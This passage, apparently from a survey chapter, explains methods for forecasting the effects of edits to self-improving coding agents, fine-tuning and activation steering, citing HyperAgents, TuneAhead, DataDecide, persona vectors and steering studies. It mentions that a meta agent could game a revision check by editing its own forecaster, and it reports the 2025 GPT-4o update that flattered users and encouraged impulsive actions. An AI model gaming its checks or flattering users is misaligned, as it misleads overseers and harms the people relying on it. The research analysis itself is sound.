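Leakage occurs when information about the test changes gets into the training records, so that a forecaster seems to predict results it has partly memorized. The usual cause in an agent's log is repetition. Ko and colleagues started with 757,186 runs, a fifth of which were repeats that differed at most in comments or spacing. They removed the repeats and tested only on programs that still had no close copy in the training data after variable names were replaced. Wang and colleagues removed each test change and its near-duplicates from the other environments' records.

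Even with copies removed, a forecaster can be tested on programs or ideas older than some of its training data. Ko and colleagues chose their test programs at random, so the training data can contain programs that AIDE wrote after a test program, including revisions of it. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training and test data, but they did not split their main data by date, and Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included some of the papers. Wen and colleagues split their data by date, which is closer to real use, where a forecaster has only past results to learn from.

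One warning sign is that the forecaster is accurate on test changes that resemble a training record but inaccurate on the rest. Another is that copying the nearest record does almost as well as the trained forecaster. A third is a large drop in accuracy on new tasks, which is easiest to interpret alongside an untrained model's results. On three tasks left out of training, Ko and colleagues' model predicted the printed output 53.3% of the time, down from 77.9%. DeepSeek, the untrained model, scored 42.1%, about the same as before, so the new tasks were probably no harder. The trained model's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 37 percentage points to 11.

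This drop means that a developer starting on a new task should expect the smaller lead. It doesn't prove leakage, because knowledge of a task is useful when the next change is for the same task. With an existing log, a reasonable check is to train the forecaster on the earliest 80% of the changes, remove near-copies from the remaining 20%, and compare its forecasts for the changes that are left with those of the nearest-record rule.

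### Learning a version's value from its descendants

A forecaster trained on immediate gains will undervalue a change that mainly helps later changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, for example, had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, estimate how promising a version is by pooling its test results with those of every version descended from it:

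estimated value = passes by the version and its descendants / all their attempts

Suppose version A passes 24 of 60 tasks, and its two children pass 33 and 36 of 60. Version B passes 27, and its children pass 24 and 21. B has the higher score, 45% against 40%. But when each version's results are pooled with its children's, A has 93/180, or 52%, and B has 72/180, or 40%.

The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to edit next. For each version, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the pooled results, then edits the version with the highest draw. Between A and B, it would pick A about 99% of the time, whereas it would pick B about 71% of the time if it used only their own scores. The randomness gives versions with few results a chance to be picked, and the program reduces that randomness as the budget runs out.

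A change with no immediate gain can lead to better descendants because the benchmark measures only how well the agent solves the test tasks. Later progress also depends on how well the agent edits its own code and how easy that code is to edit. For instance, splitting one long file into several short ones might not change the score but might make later edits less likely to break something.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that the pooled estimate correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on another. The measures used by two earlier systems, which were based on immediate scores, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. On SWE-bench Verified, the new system's best agent scored 56.7%, against 53.3% for the better of the two earlier systems. That would be a difference of only two tasks on a 60-task test. The larger gain was in computing time, which the new system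 cut by a factor of 2.38.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that knowing a version's true long-term value would be enough to make the decisions of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such as that only the final agent's score matters. This value is the expected score of the agent that the search would finally choose from that version's line. The proof doesn't guarantee that the pooled estimate leads to good decisions, because that estimate is an average of results so far. The program tests high-scoring versions more often to give them more weight in the average and bring it closer to the best agent's score.

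The estimate can't help with a version that has no descendants yet, because its pooled value is just its own score. A developer has to try some edits on a version before learning whether it is a good starting point. This is a reason to archive a few versions that showed little or no gain and try a small number of edits on each. Storing them takes almost no resources, and the version in everyday use can stay the same in the meantime.

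## Using a forecast to revise a change before testing it

The systems described so far mostly use forecasts to choose among finished candidates. Shang and colleagues drop combinations with low predicted scores, and Zheng and colleagues' agent runs only its top-ranked program. Both methods can discard a good idea because of one small mistake in it. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie and colleagues instead use the forecast as feedback on a draft. Their forecaster, the Improvement Dynamics Model, predicts the outcome of each task after a proposed edit. If the overall prediction is poor, the agent that wrote the edit revises it once before the test.

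### HyperAgents, the system it extends

The Improvement Dynamics Model is an addition to HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents in the older system can't change the prompt that turns a failure log into a proposal. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the editing procedure part of the program the system edits. Each program in the archive contains a task agent, which attempts the benchmark tasks, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can't change the tests, the underlying language model or the rule for choosing parents.

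Over five runs on Polyglot, the median score on the training tasks rose from 14% to 34%, about as much as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In some runs, the meta agents also wrote code to track scores and kept notes on their edits. In one note, a meta agent set a target of 62–64% accuracy for the next version of an agent that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. This target is an informal forecast. HyperAgents has no fixed step for scoring such forecasts or acting on them before a test, but Xie and colleagues added one.

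### One generation, step by step

1. The program draws a parent from the archive, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.
2. The parent's meta agent drafts an edit to a copy of the parent's code.
3. The forecaster reads the draft, the parent's code and results, and the archive. For each coding task, it gives probabilities for four outcomes: the patch passes the tests, the patch fails them, the run doesn't finish, or the run finishes without a patch.
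4. The program calculates the expected total score. On a coding task, the expected score is the probability that the patch passes, and the total is the average over all the tasks.
5. The program subtracts the forecaster's average past error from this total.
6. If the corrected forecast is below the parent's measured score, the meta agent receives the task forecasts and revises the draft once. Otherwise the draft stays as it is.
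7. After a revision, the forecaster makes a second forecast, this time for the revised edit.
8. The program tests the candidate, however poor the second forecast is, and adds it to the archive.
9. The program stores the information the forecaster had, the final edit, its forecast and the result on each task.

Other domains need different forecasts. In the robotics tasks, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements during training. The forecaster predicts the chance that the function is unusable and how well the robot will perform if the function is usable. If the chance of an unusable function is 20% and the predicted performance is 0.70, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56.

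The second forecast keeps the records accurate. If the system stored only the first, a successful revision would make the forecaster look too pessimistic, because the first forecast was about the unrevised draft.

Because the program tests every candidate, the forecasts don't reduce the number of tests, but the log includes results for edits with poor forecasts. The program never tests the original version of a revised draft, so the log can't show whether the originals were as bad as predicted.

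### The revision rule

The rule requests a revision when

forecast score − average past overprediction < parent's score

Suppose the parent solved 4 of the 10 tasks in the first stage of testing, for a score of 0.40. The forecaster's probabilities of success for the draft add up to 4.8, so it predicts a score of 0.48. Its last three forecasts were 0.55, 0.45 and 0.46, but the measured scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30, so it overpredicted by an average of 0.12. The corrected forecast is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, which is below 0.40, so the meta agent revises the draft. Without the correction, the draft would have passed as an improvement.

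The correction starts at zero and changes as results come in, so it is a rough estimate when there are only a few records. The gap between 0.36 and 0.40 is also less than half a task on a ten-task test, so the decision could easily have been different. A mistake does fairly little harm because the test follows either way. An unnecessary revision uses some computation and may spoil a good draft, and a missed one means testing a draft that the agent could have improved.

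The correction could also be too large for first drafts. The program estimates it from final edits, many of which the meta agent revised in response to the forecaster's objections. Such a revision may improve the forecast more than it improves the agent. The average overprediction would then be higher for final edits than for drafts, and the rule would trigger too many revisions. Xie and colleagues report a median of 27 revisions in 40 generations on coding, but without tests of the original drafts, nobody can tell how many were needed.

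### Updating the forecaster

The forecaster is also a program, with its own code and instructions around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Every five generations, a meta agent reads past changes, forecasts and outcomes, then edits this program to produce a candidate forecaster. The current forecaster stays in use for the next five generations. Afterward, the candidate forecasts the same five changes from the information available before each test.

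The candidate replaces the current forecaster if it meets two conditions on those five records:

- Its forecasts of task outcomes have a lower average error. For probabilities, the error is a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes.
- Its forecasts of total scores have a centred mean squared error no higher than the current forecaster's.

The first condition checks the detailed forecasts that the meta agent reads when revising, and the second checks the number that triggers a revision. The second ignores average bias because the revision rule subtracts it. Suppose the current forecaster's errors on the five changes are +0.12, +0.10, +0.14, +0.12 and +0.12, and the candidate's are −0.10, +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 and 0. The candidate has no average bias, but its centred error is 0.008, compared with 0.00016 for the current forecaster. It fails the second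 condition because a fixed correction can't remove errors that switch between positive and negative.

The meta agent can edit the forecaster only in this separate phase. While the agent is drafting an ordinary change, the program discards any edit it makes to the forecaster. Otherwise the agent could get a draft past the revision rule by making the forecaster's predictions more favorable.

Five records are very few for comparing two forecasters. In an example from *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), Brier scores clearly favoured one of two baseball forecasters only after about 10,000 games. Each record here covers 10 to 60 tasks, and the two forecasters may differ more than the baseball forecasters did. But forecasts for tasks in the same record tend to be wrong together, for instance when an edit breaks the agent. A candidate that is no better than the current forecaster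 still has about an even chance of meeting the first condition.

Across five coding runs, candidates had the lower task-level error in 19 of 28 comparisons. If updates made no difference and the comparisons were independent, candidates would do at least this well about 4% of the time. Xie and colleagues also compared the first and last forecasters on a fixed set of early changes. The last forecaster's error was 8.7% to 24.4% lower, depending on the domain. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the records used for the updates probably included some of those changes.

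In one coding run, the meta agent added code that reads each task's past results, calculates how often each outcome occurred, and puts those rates in the forecaster's prompt. The forecaster also got new instructions to start from these rates and depart from them when the edit gave a specific reason. For one past edit and a Python exercise called Beer Song, the old forecaster had given a 57% chance of success and a 34% chance that the patch would fail its tests. The updated version gave 32% and 58%, and the patch did fail. On five later records, the average error fell from 0.617 to 0.595.

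That is an improvement of only 3.5%, and giving each of the four outcomes a 25% chance would score 0.75. The rates themselves would be a more demanding baseline, since anyone can calculate them without a language model. A developer can also supply them from the start instead of relying on an agent to calculate them.

### Results on coding

Xie and colleagues ran each method five times for 40 generations. Their main measure is the area under the best-score curve, which is the best score found so far, averaged over the run. A run that finds good agents early gets a larger area. If two runs jump from zero to a score of 0.40, one after 10 generations and the other after 30, their areas are 0.30 and 0.10.

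The median area on Polyglot was 0.306 with forecasts, 46% higher than the 0.210 for ordinary HyperAgents. All five runs with forecasts beat the median HyperAgents run. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about 8% of the time.

Part of this advantage came from using more tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. A complete run with forecasts used 170 million tokens on average, compared with 49 million for HyperAgents. When Xie and colleagues compared the methods at about 44 million tokens each, the area was 10.9% larger with forecasts. At its average rate, the system with forecasts would have completed only about ten generations by that point.

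The extra token use came partly from better candidates. An agent that solves at least four of the first ten tasks then attempts another 50, which uses many more tokens. With forecasts, 45% of generations reached this stage, compared with 5% for HyperAgents.

The threshold also means that one or two lucky results early on can change the area for the whole run. If an agent solves fewer than four of the first ten tasks, the other 50 count as failures, so its score can't exceed 3/60, or 5%. The best-score curve stays near zero until some agent passes the threshold.

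The held-out results don't depend on that threshold. Xie and colleagues took the best agent from each run and tested it on 166 new tasks, of which the starting agent solved 27. The median gain was 13.25 percentage points (22 tasks) with forecasts and 5.42 points (9 tasks) for HyperAgents. These agents came from complete runs, so the larger token budget may explain some of the difference.

### Other domains and a transferred forecaster

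The gains in other domains were smaller. When the system worked on paper review and robotics together, forecasts increased the median area by 5.9% for paper review and 3.9% for the combined score. Robotics also improved, and all three measures were still higher with forecasts when token budgets were equal.

Xie and colleagues then used a forecaster that had developed on those two domains, with fresh task and meta agents, on a new problem, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median area was 3.4% larger than with a fresh forecaster, or 2.3% larger at equal token budgets. On 100 held-out solutions, median accuracy was 4 points higher than with the fresh forecaster and 8 points higher than with HyperAgents.

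This is only suggestive evidence that forecasting skill transfers. Four of the five runs with the transferred forecaster beat the median run with a fresh one, which would happen about a quarter of the time if transfer made no difference. All five runs also used the same forecaster, and another might not transfer as well. Xie and colleagues had chosen this one partly because it contained few rules specific to its original domains. Its instructions included general advice, such as to start from the parent's result on a task and adjust it for the edit.

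Xie and colleagues separately tested whether the forecasts depended on the proposed edit or mostly predicted "no change". They took 15 edits from the joint runs and forecast the effect of each twice, once with the code diff and modified code and once without. Including the edit reduced the average error by 16.2% for paper review and 20.0% for robotics. So the forecasts did depend on the edit, although the sample was small and included no coding edits.

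The combined error fell by 16.25%, almost the same as for paper review alone, even though the two domains have equal weight, so robotics must account for only about 2% of the combined error. In the joint runs, the first condition for replacing a forecaster therefore depends mainly on forecasts about paper review. A candidate could get much worse at predicting robotics outcomes and still meet that condition.

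### How much of the gain comes from revision

HyperAgents has neither forecasts nor a second pass over the draft, so a comparison with it can't separate the effects of the two. Xie and colleagues ran three more versions on Polyglot. One revises every draft without a forecast, one revises every draft with a forecast, and one uses the revision rule with a forecaster that never changes. The table shows medians over five runs, except for tokens, which are averages. The areas for these three versions are calculated from the differences that Xie and colleagues report.

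| Revision | Forecast | Average score on ten tasks | Generations reaching full test | Area under curve | Tokens per run (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (HyperAgents) | None | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.210 | 49 |
| Every draft | None | 29.25% | 35.0% | 0.262 | 139 |
| Every draft | Updated forecaster | 36.5% | 57.5% | 0.289 | 208 |
| Selective | Fixed forecaster | 28.25% | 30.0% | 0.279 | 135 |
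| Selective | Updated forecaster | 29.5% | 45.0% | 0.306 | 170 |

When the agent revised every draft without a forecast, the average score rose by 12.25 points. Adding forecasts raised it by another 7.25 points, so revision alone accounted for about 63% of the total improvement.

Selective revision scored 29.5%, almost the same as revising every draft without a forecast. It used only about 27 revisions per run instead of 40, so the forecasts may have helped by identifying the drafts that most needed work or by improving the revisions. If 27 revisions without forecasts produced 27/40 of the benefit of 40, the average score would be about 25%, about 4 points below selective revision. This is a rough estimate, because good agents also become parents and affect later generations. Revising 27 randomly chosen drafts would have been a better comparison.

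None of these differences is well established. The selective version's area was 0.044 larger than that of revision without forecasts, but the 95% interval runs from −0.065 to +0.093. The intervals for its advantages over the other two versions also include zero. At equal token budgets, all three advantages are smaller and their intervals still include zero. The best method also depends on the measure, since revising every draft with a forecast gave the highest average score and selective revision gave the largest area.

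The two versions that revise every draft differ only in the forecasting, so comparing them shows the effect of the forecast's content most clearly. Over 40 generations, the version with forecasts had an area 0.027 larger. At equal token budgets, its median lead was only about 0.001. The forecasts may have made each revision better, but there is no sign that they were a better use of tokens than more generations of ordinary revision.

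The evidence for updating the forecaster is also weak. The updated version scored 1.25 points higher on average than the fixed version, and its area was 0.027 larger, with an interval from −0.033 to +0.076.

Detecting differences this small takes more runs. If the true advantage over revision without forecasts is 0.044, the interval would just exclude zero with roughly 16 runs of each method. At equal token budgets, where the advantage was 0.012, each method would need about 100 runs.

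### Why a second pass can help by itself

The large gain from revision without forecasts may seem surprising because language models often fail to improve their own answers. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-correction without outside feedback failed to improve answers to reasoning problems. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes self-revision as generating a new answer conditioned on the old one and argues that this can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer without new information.

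On a second pass, a coding agent can use tools to get new information, for example by opening the edited file and checking whether the code runs. It can also finish work it had to leave incomplete. In the syntax-error case that Xie and colleagues describe, the meta agent was editing a prompt and left some of the text outside its quotation marks, which made the Python file invalid. It noticed the problem but reached its limit on tool calls before it could finish the repair. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of an unfinished run, which triggered a revision. The meta agent then repaired the text and checked the syntax, and the resulting agent solved 11 tasks.

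The forecast was right about the draft but wasn't needed to fix it. The meta agent had already detected the error, so a second pass without a forecast would probably have fixed it too. Python's parser would also have caught it, so it makes sense to run automatic checks first and use the forecaster only for mistakes they can't find.

In a paper-review case, the forecast seems to have affected what the agent revised. The draft edit cleaned up one kind of stray character in text extracted from papers, and the forecaster pointed out that most papers would probably be unaffected. The meta agent then looked through saved inputs, found leftover prompt templates in the text, and extended the edit to remove them. The forecaster's comment was more useful than "this will fail" because the agent could learn from it that the edit was too narrow. But the agent might have found the templates on an ordinary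 second pass.

### Separating the forecast from the revision

Even if forecasts improve revisions, their accuracy may not be the reason. A forecast also gives the meta agent more text to respond to, and its criticisms may prompt a more careful check even when they are wrong. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found something similar when a language model revised prompts using feedback on its answers. When they deliberately put wrong reference answers in the feedback, accuracy didn't fall significantly on any of three sets of problems, though the experiment could have missed a small drop. They suggest that feedback mostly leads to improvements that don't depend on the particular question, such as clearer instructions about format.

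Relevant feedback matters in some settings. In He's experiment with planted rules, revisions based on a real failure gained 5.4 points on average, while four revisions made with no evidence lost 12.4. Four is too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap is large.

One control would give the meta agent a forecast written for a different draft, in the same format and of similar length. If this forecast helped as much as the real one, accuracy would not explain the benefit. The drafting step also needs a control, because in the versions with a forecaster, the request for a new edit can include a report on past forecasting errors. The first drafts may therefore already be better than those of the version without a forecaster.

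A developer could run a more precise experiment by comparing versions of the same draft. Each time the rule requests a revision, the system would save the original draft and write three revisions, each starting from the same saved session: one with no forecast, one with the real forecast and one with a mismatched forecast. It would then test all four versions on the same ten tasks. At the earlier price of about $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks, the three extra tests would cost about $2.50 per draft.

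Five runs with 27 revisions each would give 135 sets of versions to compare, for about 340 dollars in extra tests plus the cost of the revisions. Suppose the difference between two versions of a draft has a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure for a ten-task test. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 2 points, so the comparison could detect the 7-point benefit the forecasts appeared to have.

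## Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations, the values its layers compute while it processes text. Both changes are long lists of numbers that nobody can read the way a forecaster reads a code diff. People can read the training data, but the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the model learns from it.

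Fine-tuning and steering can also change behaviour unrelated to their purpose. Agents that edit a harness are bad at predicting what their edits will break, but the wording of a new prompt rule at least gives some clue about where to look. After fine-tuning, every answer depends on the changed weights, so training a model on customer-service replies might affect its arithmetic or make it agree with people more readily. Forecasters therefore measure the data, a short or small training run, or the model's activations.

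### A short trial run before fine-tuning

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict a model's score after fine-tuning from the training data and the first 100 training steps. They collected over 1,300 completed runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Every run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The datasets were variants of public collections of instructions and answers. Some contained only 500 examples, some covered a single subject area, and some had errors in up to 20% of the labels. The predicted score was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, averaged over three random seeds.

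A forecast for a new dataset and choice of training settings takes four steps:

1. The program calculates 14 features of the data, such as its size, the share of near-duplicates, the share of examples that differ greatly from the rest, and how improbable the unmodified model finds the text.
2. It trains the model for 100 steps and calculates 10 more features. These include how fast the loss (the training error) falls, how much it fluctuates, and how much it rises when the program slightly disturbs the weights.
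3. A predictor called LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, converts the 24 features into a predicted score.
4. The developer starts the full run only if the predicted score is above a chosen threshold.

The trial run and measurements take about 5% of the computing time of a full run. The table compares the forecasts with simpler ones on held-out runs. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

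| Forecast based on | Typical error (points) | Within 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extrapolated loss from the trial run | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Data features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Speed at which the loss falls | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| Scores of smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| All 24 features (TuneAhead) | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Combining the two kinds of features cut the error by more than half. The data features show problems such as duplication, and the trial run shows how this model responds to the data. Doubling the trial run to 200 steps barely improved the forecasts.

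TuneAhead's R² was 0.99 partly because the outcomes varied so much. The reported errors and R² values imply that final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. Fewer than half of the runs scored above 50%, and one scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Telling a ruined model from a working one is much easier than choosing between two good ones. If forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, TuneAhead would pick the better of two runs about 93% of the time when they differ by 3 points, but only 68% of the time when they differ by 1 point.

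The same weakness appears when the threshold is high. With a threshold of 55%, the forecasts would select 36% of the runs for full training, including 94.5% of those that exceed 55%, for a net reduction of 58% in computing time. Nearly every selected run would exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the forecasts would select 8.8% of the runs, but only about 28% of those would exceed 70%. Many runs score just below 70%, so a small forecasting error is enough to select them wrongly.

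A run that exceeds a fixed threshold could still be worse than the unmodified model, so the decision to adopt it should depend on the predicted net gain.

The test may also have suffered from leakage, because Luo and colleagues split the runs at random and many datasets were variants of the same sources. Holding out every variant of one source would be a harder test. The paper reports 370 test runs, but the percentages in its breakdowns by training setting correspond to 268, and the learning rates in one place are about ten times those in another.

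A predictor built for one model doesn't automatically work for another. Luo and colleagues trained separate predictors for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B, using about 400 runs each. The typical errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points respectively, which they attribute to the smaller logs. At roughly 3 processor-hours per run, a log of 1,300 runs takes about 3,900 processor-hours, even with one seed per run. Saving 58% of each later run would recover that time after about 2,200 candidates. The approach makes sense for a developer who constantly fine-tunes the same model or already has the records.

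Luo and colleagues describe two cases in which data features can mislead. They advise a trial run even when the features look good, because very short or repetitive datasets can look clean while the model learns little of their meaning. Text full of code or formulas can look abnormal because the model splits it into unusual tokens.

Luo and colleagues also use the predictor to diagnose bad runs. For the run that scored 20.2%, it flagged unstable training, duplicates and outliers. They lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's settings, and removed the duplicates and outliers, and the score then rose to 48.7%. The diagnosis was useful, but they made all the changes together, so the result doesn't show which problem caused the low score. The reason the predictor gave a low forecast also may not be the reason the run failed.

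### Small runs that stand in for large ones

A developer can also train a much smaller model to completion instead of starting the real run and stopping early. ProxyLM, the runner-up in the table, uses small models this way. The method is especially common for choosing pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language, because a full pretraining run is expensive.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small training runs correctly predict which of two datasets is better for training a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at a smaller size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

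Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs. If small-run and large-run scores are normally distributed, that accuracy corresponds to an R² of about 0.65. In the Gaussian model used earlier for choosing among candidates, the dataset ranked first by the small runs would then have about 81% of the best dataset's advantage over the average.

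Testing datasets on smaller models saves a lot of compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter at every size. Training a model with 150 million parameters therefore takes about 2% as much compute as training one with 1 billion. Testing all 25 datasets at the smaller size takes a little over half as much compute as a single large run.

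Ranking datasets by small training runs fails when a dataset that is worse for small models is better for large ones. In principle, a developer can predict such a reversal with a scaling law, by training models of several sizes on each dataset, fitting a curve to the results, and extrapolating to the large model. But Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none was more accurate for choosing between datasets than ranking them at a single small size with the same amount of computing. This may be because each curve needs several runs, and noise in those runs can distort the extrapolation.

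Accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models were enough to predict the winner on easy science questions. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, runs were uninformative below a certain model size. Results on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations, were hard to predict at every size. Results on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, were nearly impossible to predict because even the largest models barely learned the task. Before relying on small runs, a developer should check that the small model can do the task well enough for its score to vary with the data.

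Measuring the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer can provide more information than accuracy alone. If better data raises that probability from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the model has improved, but its accuracy doesn't change because the wrong answer is still more likely. With measures like this, small runs predicted more than 80% of the winners on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two sets of programming problems, using 0.01% of the large run's compute. By the same compute formula, that corresponds to a model with about 10 million parameters. These measures did not help on every benchmark.

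Some wrong choices were probably unavoidable because scores for the same dataset could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, even at 1 billion parameters, which made the winner of a close pair uncertain. Small edits to a single dataset would produce many close pairs, and small runs would probably rank those less accurately than they ranked the 25 datasets here. The results also don't show that the rankings would hold for models much larger than 1 billion parameters.

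### Predicting a shift in character from the training data

A forecast of benchmark scores can miss a change in how the model treats people. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, uses a model's activations to predict whether training data will strengthen traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

A trait's persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations when prompted to show the trait and when prompted to avoid it. An answer whose activations lie further along the vector's direction tends to show more of the trait.

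To forecast the effect of a dataset, they compare each answer in it with the answer the unmodified model would give to the same prompt:

projection difference = average of [(activation for the training answer − activation for the model's own answer) · v]

Here v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose the training answers average 3.1 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 2.4. The projection difference is +0.7, so training on this data should make the model more sycophantic. The 3.1 alone would be misleading, because some prompts produce high values whatever the answer.

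The projection difference correlated strongly with how much models showed the trait after training. Chen and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the model along each vector, and that shift correlated with the trait scores at 0.76 to 0.97. Measuring the shift requires the trained model, so it can check the vectors but can't forecast the effect of training. Some of the datasets were designed to bring out these traits strongly. As with the deliberately harmful ideas in Bansal and colleagues' test, the resulting wide range probably raises the correlations, and they may be lower for ordinary datasets that differ only slightly.

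Reading the data is a less reliable way to find side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found that in 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers correctly named a behaviour that such data induced, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model did so in 86% of trials, partly because it often named one very common effect.

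### Side effects of steering

A direction in the activations can also serve as the change itself. Activation steering adds it while the model writes, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Activation steering takes no training, but steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in three open models. The researchers steered one behaviour at a time at five strengths, and another language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the side effects tested were statistically significant. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point.

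Developers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity of two steering directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, but the actual side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

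Ong and colleagues instead forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered answers:

1. They record activations at the layer where steering would act and at a layer four or five steps later, along with the judge's scores for each answer.
2. For each behaviour, they train a probe, a set of weights r that predicts the judge's score from the later activations.
3. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. This is the propagation map.
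4. They multiply a steering direction v by W to estimate how steering will change the later layer, then take the inner product with each probe.

The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is

forecast effect = (W v_A) · r_B

A positive result means that steering towards A should strengthen B. The forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A because each behaviour has both a steering direction and a separate probe. Suppose that, after propagation, A's direction is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), while their probes are (1, −0.3) and (0.5, 1). Steering towards A should then strengthen B by 0.5 units, and steering towards B should weaken A by 0.3 units. The cosine similarity of the two propagated directions is 0, so a forecast based on it would predict no side effects.

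For each model, the probes and map needed between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers, while measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers. The table shows how well each method ranked the effects of a held-out steering direction, measured by average rank correlation.

| Method | Information needed | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity | Steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
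| Probes without the map | Ordinary answers | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probes and map | Ordinary answers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | Measured effects of other directions | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Effects of the most similar direction | Measured effects of other directions | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The correlations with probes and map were 0.27 to 0.37 for a behaviour whose side effects the forecaster had not seen. All these forecasts are far below the limit set by noise, since repeated measurements would correlate with each other at 0.8 to 0.9.

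The correlations in the table cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. Ong and colleagues also tuned one setting of the propagation map using measured side effects of other behaviours. With that setting fixed instead of tuned, the correlations in the table fall to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35. A developer with no steered answers can't tune the setting this way, so these lower figures are a fairer guide.

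The forecasts were more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity did almost as well on its own top 10%, at 66% to 75%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

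The method missed most of the large side effects. The 10% of effects it predicted to be largest included only 18% to 23% of the actual largest 10%, about twice as many as a random selection would. When it correctly identified a large effect, it also predicted the direction correctly at least 90% of the time.

A simple average worked better than the forecasts for deciding which behaviours to test, since some behaviours change a lot whichever direction the developer steers. When Ong and colleagues picked the five behaviours with the largest average effects from other steering directions, 42% to 54% of the picks were among the behaviours that changed most, against 25% to 34% for the forecasts. The average requires a record of earlier steering tests, so it isn't available for a model's first change. Adding the new forecasts to the effects of the most similar direction improved the rankings slightly.

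Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's estimate with the activation change they measured during steering, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. A perfect map would therefore make much difference only on Gemma-3-12B. A probe trained on ordinary text may be inaccurate on activations that steering has pushed outside their usual range.

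The outcomes also depend on an AI judge. A second AI judge largely agreed with the first. But when one of the paper's authors rated answers on 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings agreed closely enough to meet a preset standard on only four.

### The 2025 sycophancy rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company had expected the update to be an improvement.

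The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

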